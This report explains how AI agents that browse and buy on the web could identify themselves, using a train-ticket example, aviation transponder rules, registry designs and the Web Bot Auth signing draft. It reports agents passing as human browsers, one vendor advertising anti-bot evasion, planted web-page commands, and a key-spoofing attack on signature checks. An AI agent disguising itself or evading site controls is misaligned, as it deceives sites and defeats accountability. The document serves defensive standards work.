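# Shared rules for AI agents and people on the same digital infrastructure

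## Agents on websites built for people

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on digital services, such as opening pages, filling in forms, buying or posting, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Most of the websites, payment systems and forums that agents now use were designed for human visitors before agents existed. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), the designers assumed that each visitor was one individual who moved at human speed, read for personal use, and could face social and legal consequences for behaving badly. Sites rarely had to check these assumptions because they held for almost all visitors. They do not hold for software that can open dozens of pages at once while its user is asleep. Much of the current work on rules for agents tries to restore these conditions through explicit requirements.

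### The parties to a train ticket

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a train from Lyon to Paris on Friday morning and buy the ticket if it costs less than €60. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists booking travel and buying tickets among the everyday uses of AI browsers.

The user is the person who wants to go to Paris. The operator is the company that runs the agent and can change or stop it. The site is the rail company's website and the people who run it. Other people are on the site too, such as a traveller looking at the same last cheap seat or an employee answering the help chat. They haven't agreed to anything, but they bear some of the harm if the agent behaves badly.

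The operator is the hardest of these to identify, because it need not be the firm that trained the model or built the tools. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, describes the problem from the perspective of Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and more than a fifth of the web. A site's owner may trust a large platform but know nothing about the person who built a weekend project on it.

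### What the site can see

To show a timetable, a browser or agent sends the site's server a request, a message that asks for a page or submits a form. The server sends back a response. Both messages follow HTTP, the web's common protocol, and include headers, which are labelled lines of information about the message. A header in the request may link it to a logged-in account.

Every request also comes from an IP address, the number to which the site sends its response. An address points to a network, such as a cloud provider or a household connection, and many clients can share an address. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent* that shared addresses are one reason firewalls block Google's agent even after a site has decided to let it in.

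The User-Agent string is a header that names the software making a request. The string Google documents for its hosted agents looks much like an ordinary Chrome browser's, with the name "Google-Agent" and a link to an explanation added. Because anyone can copy the string, Google also publishes the IP address ranges its agents use, and a site can disregard the name when a request comes from any other address.

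The response begins with a status code, a three-digit number that indicates the outcome. A 200 means success, a 403 means refusal and a 404 means the page is missing. A 429 means the client has sent too many requests, and codes from 500 upwards mean a fault on the server.

A website keeps little information about an agent's visit after it ends. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one site's logs, had five pieces of information about each group of requests: the page's path, the name in the User-Agent string, whether Cloudflare had verified the client, the network and the status code. A rail company could not learn from these that the user had set a limit of €60. Even the name is of limited use. The study found almost no verified fetches from Anthropic's assistant and none from Perplexity's, which could mean that the assistants seldom visited or that Cloudflare could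 not verify them.

### Crawlers, fetchers and browser agents

Three kinds of automated client might access the Lyon train timetable. A crawler fetches many pages on its own schedule, for a search index or for training data, and may have copied the timetable weeks ago. A user-triggered fetcher fetches the page when a user asks an AI assistant whether there is a train before nine. A browser agent operates a web browser as a person would, often while logged in to the user's accounts, so it can choose a seat and pay for the ticket.

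Rules made for crawlers fit fetchers badly. The file robots.txt, in which a site lists what automated clients may fetch, dates from 1994 and was designed for search crawlers. According to Google's documentation, its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because a user requested the fetch. This is partly reasonable, since nobody expects a person to consult robots.txt before opening a page. But fetchers do more than browsers. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) shows that they also rewrite the page for a model to read, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use the stored copy to answer later questions from other users. After a page changed, the old version could persist in answers for about 30 minutes to more than a day, so an assistant may list a fare as available half an hour after it sold out. The web's existing rules for browsers, crawlers and stored copies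 each cover part of this behaviour, and the vendor picks which to follow.

A browser agent that runs on the user's own computer, in the user's own account, may look to the site exactly like the user. The site then applies its rules for human visitors to the agent by default, including CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. If the site instead blocks everything automated, it turns away customers who want to buy through an agent.

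Classification schemes do not yet agree on how to group agents. Cloudflare's "Agent" category, as Lee and Becker describe it, includes both the fetcher behind ChatGPT and an AI model driving Chrome. In July 2026 the company announced that from 15 September it would block this category by default on pages with advertisements, for sites new to its network. Under that setting, a rail company that shows hotel adverts beside its timetable would block both the fetcher and an agent buying a ticket for a user. Cloudflare has a separate label for checkout actions, but the switches it offers every customer are for search, agents and training. The proposal *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) instead separates agents that fetch for a service, such as an answer engine, from agents that fetch for a particular person and should inherit that person's entitlements. This distinction would matter a good deal for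 the ticket-buying agent, since a railcard discount belongs to the user.

### Four duties

According to the website of the AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, there are no established standards for how agents should behave on the web. There is only a patchwork of conventions, draft standards and laws, most of which serve one of four duties.

An agent should say what it is. It should give the rail site a name that the site can check, and signed requests are the most developed method for this. It should also tell the employee in the help chat that they are dealing with an AI system, which some laws already require.

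An agent on a website built for people should follow the site's stated rules, such as which pages a program may fetch or how many tickets one customer may buy.

On a website built for people, an agent should give way to human users. An agent that holds six seats while it compares fares keeps six travellers from booking them, and one that repeats a failed search every second slows the site for everyone.

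Someone must also be accountable for what the agent does. If it buys forty tickets instead of one, the rail company needs a way to contact the agent's operator and find out what the user had authorised.

These duties can conflict with an agent's task. A site can easily block an agent that gives its name, while one that passes for Chrome may get through. According to Lee and Becker, Cloudflare encourages honesty by giving truthful operators more access. Chowdhury similarly reserves subscriptions and paid content for clients that sign their requests. Neither reward is guaranteed yet. Google's agent gives its name, but according to Rijo, a site that has admitted it may still stop it with a CAPTCHA inside the page, or when it adds an item to the basket.

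### How much of the traffic is agents

Headlines about bots outnumbering people are a poor guide to the number of agents. Chowdhury compares two of the best-known figures. Imperva, a security company, counted all requests to its customers, including those from one program to another, and attributed 51 percent to automated clients in 2024 and more than 53 percent in 2025. Cloudflare counted only requests for HTML pages, the documents that a browser displays, and attributed 57.5 percent to automated clients in June 2026.

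Bots are a minority when HTTP requests of every kind are counted. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, puts their share at 35.49 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13 percent a year before. IBM's *The web's top user?* gives Cloudflare's June figure as a share of HTTP requests, which seems to confuse this measure with the narrower one. Treating all bots as agents is a worse confusion. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" crossed a threshold in 2026, but their figure covers all non-human traffic, including search crawlers, price scrapers and programs that check whether a site is up.

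Figures for AI alone are much smaller. On Cloudflare's network in 2025, Googlebot (which crawls for both search and AI) made 4.5 percent of HTML requests, and all other AI bots together made 4.2 percent. Cloudflare also saw AI crawling triggered by users' questions, which it calls "user action" crawling, grow more than fifteenfold during the year.

The most useful figures on agents that operate a web browser come from HUMAN Security, a company that detects bots for about 1,200 customers. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports from these figures that such agents accounted for 1.7 percent of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, after growing nearly eightyfold in a year. That growth must have started from a very small base. About 77 percent of the agents' interactions took place on product and search pages, so most of their activity was closer to browsing than to buying.

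The growth has not been steady either. Akamai, which like Cloudflare carries traffic for large sites, saw agent activity fall in nearly every industry after the shopping week of late November 2025, while AI bot traffic as a whole rose. Akamai attributes the fall to users having finished experimenting and to many sites being too imprecise for agents to use. A drop in activity after the year's busiest shopping days would also explain some of it. More recently, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI agent traffic rose 41.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with a surge in browsers with built-in agents. The figure comes from DataDome, which sells protection against bots, and all the other companies that supplied these measurements sell something similar. It is fairly certain that agent traffic is growing, but the present share of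 browser agents is still uncertain.

Another reason for doubt is that a network can count only the agents it recognises. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a distinct tag in every web address they gave to an AI service, so they could trace each request whatever name it carried. Fetchers from OpenAI and Anthropic used their own names. xAI's fetcher sent the User-Agent string of a Mac browser, made a median of six requests per question, and came from more than a thousand networks. In a sample of 100 of its requests, only 38 came from hosting providers. A site that relied on names and addresses could easily have mistaken the other 62 for requests from people.

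### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest account of what operators publish about their agents' conduct. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates because they were highly autonomous, prominent, open to the public and usable for general tasks. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, five are browser agents and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build agents. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using documentation, websites, demonstrations, papers and governance documents up to 31 December 2025. They did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

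| What the researchers found in public documents | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |
| Stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges | 7 |
| Browser-like User-Agent strings, with home or local IP addresses | 6 |
| A statement that the operator's crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
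| Signed requests | 1 |

The first two rows count cases where the researchers found no public information. They recorded these as "None found" and used "None" only for a confirmed absence. Any of the 21 agents may therefore identify itself as an AI in every conversation, even if its operator has not published a commitment to that. Nor does a published commitment prove that an agent follows it. The six statements about robots.txt concern crawlers, so they don't show how a browser agent from the same company behaves. A rail company that wants to know how a given agent will behave often has no documentation to consult and no commitment to hold the operator to.

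The researchers did find documentation for the six agents with browser-like strings, and they describe these agents as mimicking human traffic. Some of the resemblance is incidental, because an agent inside a browser on the user's laptop naturally has that browser's string and that household's address. In other cases it is deliberate. The company behind the agent Browser Use advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Perplexity, whose browser agent is called Comet, defends fetching pages that robots.txt disallows by arguing that an AI assistant works just as a human assistant would. Amazon was unpersuaded and threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The two companies disagree about whether the visit is the user's or the agent's. If it is the user's, the agent has no more need to identify itself than a browser does. But a human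 assistant at a ticket counter is visibly a different person from the customer, while Comet in a user's account is not visibly separate from the user.

Operators also differ on when an agent needs the user's approval. According to the Index, ChatGPT Agent needs it for sensitive steps such as checkout, while Comet continues on its own once it has started.

The sample leans towards large companies and popular products, so small operators may do better or worse. The researchers read documents only in English and Mandarin. The paper has since appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and the 2025 edition is still the current one, though parts of it are out of date. Google's *Changelog* shows that the company added the Google-Agent name and its address ranges to its documentation on 20 March 2026. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests in the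 Index, but by 4 May some of Google's automated clients had begun to sign theirs.

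## What an agent's identifier should say

An identifier should let a site tell one agent from another and let an investigator find out who is responsible for each. An identifier that reveals too much also lets strangers track the user. Aviation regulators have faced this problem for years, and have had to decide what data everyone may receive, what only the authorities may look up, and who may use the data for other purposes.

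### What aircraft and drones broadcast

A transponder is a radio on an aircraft that replies when it receives a query. According to Pilot Institute's *FAA Transponder Requirements Explained*, the reply contains a code that air traffic control specifies. There are only 4,096 codes, so controllers reuse them, and a code identifies a flight rather than an aircraft. The US transponder rule, *14 CFR 91.215*, also requires transponders to report altitude in Class A, B and C airspace (high altitudes and the surroundings of busier airports), within 30 miles of certain major airports, and almost everywhere at or above 10,000 feet.

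ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Out) sends its information without needing a query. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Frequently Asked Questions*, aircraft have needed this equipment since 1 January 2020 in the airspace that 14 CFR 91.225 defines, which is largely the airspace where they need a transponder.

*Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists 19 items an aircraft must broadcast. They include its position, altitude, velocity and size, its call sign, any emergency, and a 24-bit address that normally belongs to that aircraft alone. The aircraft also broadcasts how accurate its position is, so that anyone receiving it can judge how far to rely on it. It sends its position at least once a second while moving and every five seconds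 while stationary at an airport. The owner's name is not on the list, so anyone who wants it has to look up the address in the aircraft registry.

Drones have a separate system called Remote ID. The eCFR's *Operating Requirement*, from 14 CFR part 89, generally requires a drone that needs registration to broadcast its identity from takeoff to shutdown. If the broadcast stops, the pilot must land as soon as practicable. Pilots may fly without the equipment in areas the FAA has recognised for this, if they keep the drone in sight. They cannot substitute ADS-B Out, probably because so many drones would crowd its frequencies.

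According to the rule's text in CustomsMobile's *Minimum message elements broadcast by standard remote identification unmanned aircraft*, a drone sends either its serial number or a session ID, along with its position and that of the control station. Rupprecht Law explains that most personal wireless devices within range can receive the message, but only the FAA and the agencies it authorises can match the number to a registered owner. Remote ID reveals more than a licence plate, which the FAA notes many people compare it to, because it also shows where the pilot is standing. A passer-by could therefore find the pilot without using any registry.

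The authorities took longer to make the look-up work than to require the broadcast. In June 2024 the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that police might continue to face delays in getting information to investigate drones. The GAO later recorded that the FAA showed police a look-up application at a conference in March 2026. Most police forces still send requests through an intermediary. The FAA also warns that a missing record doesn't show that a flight is unlawful.

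### Privacy and disputed uses in aviation

Anyone with an ADS-B receiver can follow a particular aircraft, so the FAA lets owners request a temporary address in place of the permanent one (*ADS-B Privacy*). The public registry does not connect the temporary address to the owner, but the FAA can still identify the aircraft for police and security agencies. An aircraft can have only one temporary address at a time and cannot change it in flight, and its operator must wait 20 days before requesting another.

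The FAA's *Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD)* describes a programme that instead removes identifying data from the feed the agency supplies to others. The aircraft still broadcasts as before, so people with their own receivers can follow it. The FAA's *Request to Withhold Aircraft Ownership Data* explains that private owners can also ask the agency to keep their names and addresses off its public websites.

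These measures leave open what other people may do with the data. More than 100 US airports have joined a programme that uses ADS-B data to bill aircraft operators, according to AIN's *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire* (2026). Walsh (2026), in *California Pilots Challenge Use of ADS-B Data for Aircraft Taxes*, reports that Los Angeles County uses the data to identify aircraft for property tax. In 2024, Congress barred the FAA from using the data to investigate pilots, but third parties kept finding new uses for it, as AIN's *AOPA Asks FAA to Block ADS-B Tracking for Fees* (2024) describes.

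The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Speak up to stop ADS-B misuse* argues that such uses discourage pilots from adopting the equipment. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told FLYING, in *FAA Administrator on ADS-B Billing*, that the agency would object to uses that could encourage pilots to disable safety equipment. His warning does not include a count of pilots who have done so.

The opposing argument is that aircraft owners owe these charges anyway. *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act* (Ryan, 2026) describes a House bill that would forbid using ADS-B data to identify aircraft for charges without the owner's consent. Airports could still charge landing fees. A consumer group calls the provision a tax break for the jet-set and says it would make taxes harder to collect. House and Senate leaders announced an agreement in principle on aviation safety on 17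 November 2026, but *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) does not list the billing limit among the agreement's provisions.

The same incentive would apply to agents, and more strongly, because an operator can stop sending an identifier by changing a setting. If rail companies used identifiers to charge frequent searchers higher fares, even honest operators would have a reason to stop sending them.

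### *IDs for AI Systems*

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed IDs for AI that work much like an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the aircraft's maintenance history. Each ID contains a unique string, called the identifier, and attributes, which are facts that other people can look up with the string.

The identifier refers to an instance, which here means a context window (the text the model is working from) together with the user who started it. For a chatbot, this is roughly one conversation. The unit is this small because two copies of the same system can behave very differently. One copy may have harmful instructions, or have read a web page where an attacker planted commands, while thousands of others work normally. If the rail company can recognise only the product, it has to block every copy or none.

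Attributes can cover an instance's behaviour (such as past incidents), its properties (such as test results), its context (such as the instructions it runs under) and its relationships (such as which agent created it). For a first version, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes: the developer's published description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and links to the instances that created this one or that it created.

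A shared identifier would help sites, operators and police. Suppose a shopping agent malfunctions and floods a dozen sites with malformed requests. Each site can block the agent, but that does not stop it from moving on to other sites. With a shared identifier, the sites' reports all reach the operator under the same ID, and the operator can shut the agent down. Police could also follow the links from an agent that makes scam calls to the agent that created it, and from there to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could often do this by tracing IP addresses, so the ID might only save time.

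A party that receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that its stated author issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Digital signatures can help with these checks, but they don't guarantee that the contents are true. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, so a genuine ID linking to that card could have led to an outdated description.

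Users and operators have little reason to adopt IDs unless someone rewards them for it. Chan and colleagues suggest that sites could limit how often agents without IDs can make requests, and that governments could require IDs for large financial transactions. They cite HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, as a precedent. It spread without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned users about insecure sites and a free service, Let's Encrypt, automatically issued the necessary certificates.

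They also admit that IDs have considerable limits. People may ignore IDs or misread them. Users can lend an ID to someone else, or pass on what they bought with it. If attackers can forge IDs, investigators may accuse innocent users, so an ID should not be the only evidence. The proposal also leaves open how people who run their own agents, without an operator, would get an ID.

For these reasons they recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. A €60 train ticket is not a large payment, so the stronger reason for an ID in this example is that the agent talks to an employee in the help chat.

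### Model, product or running instance

A model's name is easy to publish but does little to distinguish one agent from another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls such labels partial identifiers. Two agents from the same release share a version tag and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. A product name such as Google-Agent is more useful to a site operator who wants to know which company to contact. But if one copy of an agent buys forty tickets, only an identifier for the running instance can distinguish it from a copy that bought one.

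Chan and colleagues put two of these levels in one string. The first half is the same for every copy of a system, and the second half is unique to each copy. The rail company could then block one copy for its own fault, or the whole system for a fault that all copies share.

It isn't always obvious when a new instance begins. Chan and colleagues would keep the old ID when a user reopens a saved conversation, because the conversation's history still helps explain the agent's behaviour. If a conversation splits into two branches, each would get a new ID linked to the original. Operators will miss some instances. For example, a user can combine two companies' chatbots into one agent, and neither company would see the result.

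### Public and restricted attributes

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an architecture that participants designed at a workshop in August 2026. An agent's operator or user would register a profile with a third party. The profile would list the agent's underlying models, the tests they have been through, the agent's provider, the person or company it acts for, and what they have authorised it to do. A site could ignore identity, check only that the agent has a registered identifier, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process after an agent had caused harm.

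US airspace rules work in a similar way, with stricter requirements where a collision is likelier or would do more damage. For the rail company, this could mean asking for nothing when an agent reads the timetable and for a registered identifier when it holds a seat. One reasonable division of the information would be this:

| Information about the ticket agent | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| Operator, product and a contact for faults | The rail company, on every visit |
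| Identifier of the running agent | The rail company, from the first seat hold |
| Confirmation that a registered person is responsible | The rail company, before payment |
| The registered person's legal name | The registry, unless a legal authority demands it |
| The €60 limit and the user's other instructions | The user and the operator |

The last row departs from the workshop's design, in which a profile may describe both the agent's authority and its goal. A rail company that could read "up to €60" would have little reason to offer a seat at €45. An agent can prove that it may make a particular purchase without revealing the most its user would pay.

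### Permanent and pairwise identifiers

A permanent identifier is the same wherever the agent goes. *TessIndex* (2026) describes a registry that gives each agent a random 96-bit number, long enough that two agents will almost certainly never receive the same one. Such an identifier lets an agent build a reputation and lets sites warn each other about it. It also lets sites combine their records, so a railway, a pharmacy and a dating site could discover that the same agent had visited all three.

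A pairwise pseudonymous identifier differs for each site. One way to produce it is with a one-way function F and a secret key that only the registry holds:

identifier = F(secret key, record in the registry, name of the site)

The same inputs always give the same result, so the rail company recognises a returning agent. The pharmacy receives a different string, and nobody without the key can tell that the two strings belong to the same agent. The registry has the key, so it can trace either string to the responsible person. In Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, sites would ask the registry to trace an agent when they needed to.

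Pairwise identifiers make it harder for sites to warn each other about an agent. If the agent floods a dozen sites, each reports a different string. The sites would have to send their reports to the registry or the operator, which could then recognise that all twelve concerned the same agent.

China has the most detailed design for tracing. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national system that they helped to build and that was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. For an individual user it works as follows:

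1. The user proves their identity once, with a facial check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The service sends a reference number to the State Information Center, a separate government body. The number always stands for that person at the Center, and any other organisation would receive a different one. The Center never learns the person's name.
3. The user registers each agent's public key, a number with which others can check the agent's signatures. The Center issues a credential confirming that a verified person is responsible for the agent.
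4. The agent presents proof of this credential to services that demand it. They keep a record of the proof but see neither the name nor the reference number.
5. To trace a harmful act, a legal authority compels the Center to hand over the reference number, and then compels the ministry's service to match it to a name.

He and colleagues argue that an agent system needs such a path. Monitoring shows what an agent did, a bad reputation may deter it, and technical limits prevent some harm, but none of these identifies someone a victim can hold legally responsible. Their design uses the pairwise number only between the two government bodies. The agent's public address is the same everywhere, so sites can compare records about the agent, though they cannot learn the user's name.

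Pairwise identifiers also protect the user less once the agent buys something. Many train tickets carry the passenger's name, and the user probably pays by card, so the rail company knows who the user is once the agent has bought the ticket. The identifier protects the user mainly while the agent is searching and at sites where it buys nothing.

### Who keeps the registry

An operator can publish the facts about its agents itself, as Google does with its address ranges. This is inexpensive and requires nobody's permission, but a dishonest operator can publish false information, and the information may disappear if the company closes.

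A registry run by a third party can check what operators submit. *TessIndex* keeps agents' details in a central database, with further records on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), users generate the identifier themselves and register it on a blockchain after a check confirms that they are real people without revealing who they are. This avoids dependence on one company's database, though users must still trust whoever performs the check.

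*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes identifying an agent from registering it. An identifier shows that an agent took part in something, while registration under the paper's own scheme also names the legal person who must answer for the agent. The paper cites Werbach's proposal for tiers of registration modelled on company law, the lowest of which would only give the agent a unique identifier. The EU already has a register of AI systems, but according to the paper it covers only the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, so it probably omits most agents.

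There is very little evidence on how well any of these registries would work. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale. He and colleagues wrote before their system launched and report no measurements from its use.

### Three copies of the ticket agent

Suppose the agent copies itself into three sub-agents to check three Friday trains at once, and each puts a seat on hold at the rail company's site. If they give only the product's name, the company cannot tell whether they are holding seats for one customer or three.

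In the Chinese system, sub-agents that use the same connection software share their parent's key. The rail company would see a single agent with three holds, so it could easily enforce a limit per customer. But if two of the copies each bought a ticket, no one could tell from the records which one had made the mistake. He et al. acknowledge this limitation. Cancelling the shared key to block the faulty copy would also block the other two.

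Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, each copy would have its own identifier and a link to the parent. The rail company could then count the three holds together and still block just one copy. But the links depend on cooperation, because a user can avoid them by pasting the same instructions into three new conversations. An operator could detect this only by comparing what its users type, which is more intrusive.

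A registry can get a similar result with pairwise identifiers if it derives one string from the user's record and another from the copy's. The three copies then have the same first string at the rail company's site but different second strings. The link to the parent must also be pairwise, because otherwise the same parent identifier would appear at every site a copy visited, and the sites could use it to combine their records.

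If the copies instead go to the rail company and two ticket resellers, none of these sites can see that another has already sold the user a ticket. The operator has to prevent duplicate purchases, for example by letting only the parent agent pay.

Copies can also be very short-lived. Hadfield and colleagues want a system to handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years, and to track how they fork, clone and merge. In the ticket example, the registry would have to keep a sub-agent's record at least until the user could no longer dispute the purchase, long after the sub-agent had stopped. According to the survey *AI Identity* (2026), agents already create sub-agents and act across organisations, but no technical standard covers the whole process by which a user or agent delegates authority.

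### The surveillance objection

Anyone who can track an agent by its identifier can also track its user. Chan and colleagues compare the identifier to the cookies advertisers use to track people across websites. A long-running agent's record could reveal what its user buys and plans. Companies could then try to influence the agent's purchases, and governments could force operators to reveal who uses particular systems. The dispute over ADS-B adds to the concern, since many pilots installed the equipment for safety and now receive bills because of it.

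Defenders of identifiers reply that sites can limit their demands for identifiers to consequential actions, that pairwise identifiers (a different one for each site) stop sites from combining their records, and that a registry can withhold names until a court or similar authority requires them. These measures protect fairly well against companies, because a site cannot sell or leak a name it never received, but they are much weaker against a government.

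He and colleagues acknowledge that both bodies holding the Chinese records belong to the same state, and that nothing technical prevents an authority that can compel both from identifying anyone. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to check a complete trace. The system does not notify people when an authority identifies them.

They discuss two alternatives to their own design. Users could hold their own credentials and decide what to disclose, as with the EU's digital identity wallets, but then a user who had caused harm could refuse to disclose anything. Alternatively, several parties could each hold part of a cryptographic key, and a user's name would be revealed only if enough of them cooperated. They accept that splitting the key would resist abuse better than their own design, but object that the keys would be hard to manage on a national scale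 and that the state would probably appoint the key-holders anyway.

Their test is whether users have more to fear from companies or from the state. They conclude that nobody should deploy a system like theirs where courts cannot restrain the tracing authority, but they leave open whether courts in China can. This is a serious gap in the case for the Chinese system, because its users' privacy depends on the answer.

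Stronger privacy also makes it harder for victims to find out who is responsible. Someone defrauded by an anonymous agent has to start a legal process to learn this, and few people would do that over a €60 ticket. A public contact for the operator would help in small cases, since the operator can stop the agent and refund the money without naming the user.

### The exclusion objection

Once enough sites expect identifiers, agents without them may become almost useless. Chan and colleagues worry that users would then have to accept the privacy risks of identifiers to avoid being shut out. People who run their own agents would be worst affected, because they have no operator to issue an ID. Sites might also rank users by the information attached to their agents and unfairly refuse some users.

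Chan and colleagues answer that sites should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps at a slower rate, and that a free service like Let's Encrypt could issue IDs to people who run their own agents. Both measures would help, but there would still be pressure to get an ID. As He and colleagues point out, registration in China is voluntary under present law, but the practical need for it grows as more services require it. If a rail company lets unidentified agents read its timetable but not use its checkout, they still cannot buy tickets.

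Identity systems could also create extra work for people who use no agent. Hadfield and colleagues note that these systems can leave people having to prove that they are not agents.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

A penalty that attaches only to an agent's identifier achieves little, because the user can delete the agent and start another within seconds. Aircraft are few, expensive and physical, and the authorities license their pilots, so an owner cannot escape a bad record by quickly creating a new aircraft. An owner who misuses a temporary address can lose it, and the aircraft then has to fly under its permanent one.

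Drones are a closer match, since they are cheap and numerous, and Remote ID relies on a registration that identifies the owner. An agent registry would likewise have to attach penalties to the user or operator. The Chinese system does this by verifying each person once and requiring a deliberate step to link each new agent to that person. He and colleagues expect some people to evade it by paying or coercing others to register agents for them, as has happened with other real-name systems. A trace would then correctly identify the registered person, who might know nothing about what the agent did.

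Aviation can also check identification against physical evidence. The 19 items in an ADS-B message do not include a signature, but a false position is hard to maintain when radar or another pilot can see where the aircraft really is. Radar can also detect an aircraft that broadcasts nothing, whereas a website has no equivalent way to find an agent that sends no identifier.

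## Signing an agent's web requests and checking the signature

An identifier is of little use to a site if anyone can copy it. Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard that lets a site check where a request came from. The agent signs the request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and their draft belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

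The draft builds on RFC 9421, HTTP Message Signatures, a general IETF standard for signing parts of a web message. Web Bot Auth adds rules on what an automated client must sign and where a site can find the key.

### Why names, addresses and shared secrets fail

Anyone can copy a User-Agent string, and even an honest agent may struggle to identify itself clearly with one. An agent that drives Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even when it is also trying to show sites that it isn't an ordinary browser.

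An IP address is harder to fake, but several companies may have a claim to the same one. A small operator usually rents servers from a cloud provider. The provider lists the addresses as its own, the operator lists them as its agent's, and a site has little evidence that the operator is the one renting the servers. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is slow and expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

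At the first meeting on the project, in July 2025, sites described the practical effects, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The BBC reported that bots made 23 percent of requests to its website. It said few of them published their networks and it struggled to keep up as names and addresses changed. Vercel, which hosts websites, could verify more than 100 bots but had to maintain a library of their different methods.

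An agent could instead agree on a password with each site. This works for a few sites, but an agent that might visit any site would need a separate agreement with each one. If it gave them all the same password, any of them could impersonate it to the others, and changing the password would mean contacting every site.

### Public-key signatures

A public-key signature lets people check who signed a text without giving them the means to forge a signature. The operator generates a matching pair of numbers, called keys, then keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A program combines the private key with a text to produce the signature, which is a string of characters. Anyone can then run a calculation on the text, the signature and the public key, which succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has changed the text since. Nobody can feasibly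 work out the private key from the public one. The rail company needs only the public key, so it holds no secret that it could leak or misuse, and the operator can use one pair of keys with every site.

### A signed request, step by step

Suppose the ticket agent asks the rail company's site for Friday's trains. Under Meunier and Major's draft, the process works as follows:

1. The operator publishes its public key in a key directory, a small file at a standard location on its own HTTPS website.
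2. The agent signs parts of its request and adds three headers. Signature-Agent gives the address of the operator's keys, Signature-Input lists the signed parts and the signature's settings, and Signature contains the signature itself.
3. The site reads the address and fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The site picks out the right key, reassembles the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature and its expiry time.
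5. The site stores the keys for as long as the directory allows, which is one day in the draft's example. Later requests need no further fetch.
6. The site applies its own policy. It may admit the agent, slow it down or refuse it.

Meunier and Major illustrate this with a request between two invented hosts:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| @authority | origin.example.com | The host that the request is for |
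| signature-agent | signer.example.com | Where the site can find the keys |
| created | 1700000000 | When the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| expires | 1700011111 | When the signature stops being valid |
| keyid | ba3e64== | A fingerprint of the public key, for finding it in the directory |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Separates these signatures from those made for other purposes |

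An agent may sign @target-uri, the full address of the page, in place of @authority. It must include all the other fields.

The check has three possible outcomes. A request is verified if everything passes and invalid if the signature, key or timing fails. It is unverified if the site could not get the information it needed, perhaps because the operator's directory was down. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat this last outcome as one clue among others about the sender.

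A site should also distinguish a missing key from an outage. If the directory loads without the key, the operator has withdrawn the key and the site must stop accepting it. If the directory fails to load, the site keeps its stored copy, because otherwise a short outage would cancel the operator's keys everywhere.

Fetching a directory carries some risk because the client chooses the address. A hostile client could direct the site to an enormous file or to a machine inside the site's internal network. Sites therefore need to limit which addresses they fetch, how long they wait and how much they download.

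Checking the signature also takes time. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer first, check the signature before it expires, and penalise the caller's later requests if the check fails. This would suit a request to view a timetable better than a request to make a payment.

### Matching the key to the address

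A site must look up each key by both its keyid and the address where it was published. Suppose the rail company stores keys by keyid alone. An attacker publishes a key at its own address and makes one ordinary request, so the company stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with that key but puts OpenAI's address in the Signature-Agent header. The company finds the keyid, the signature passes, and the company records a visit from OpenAI.

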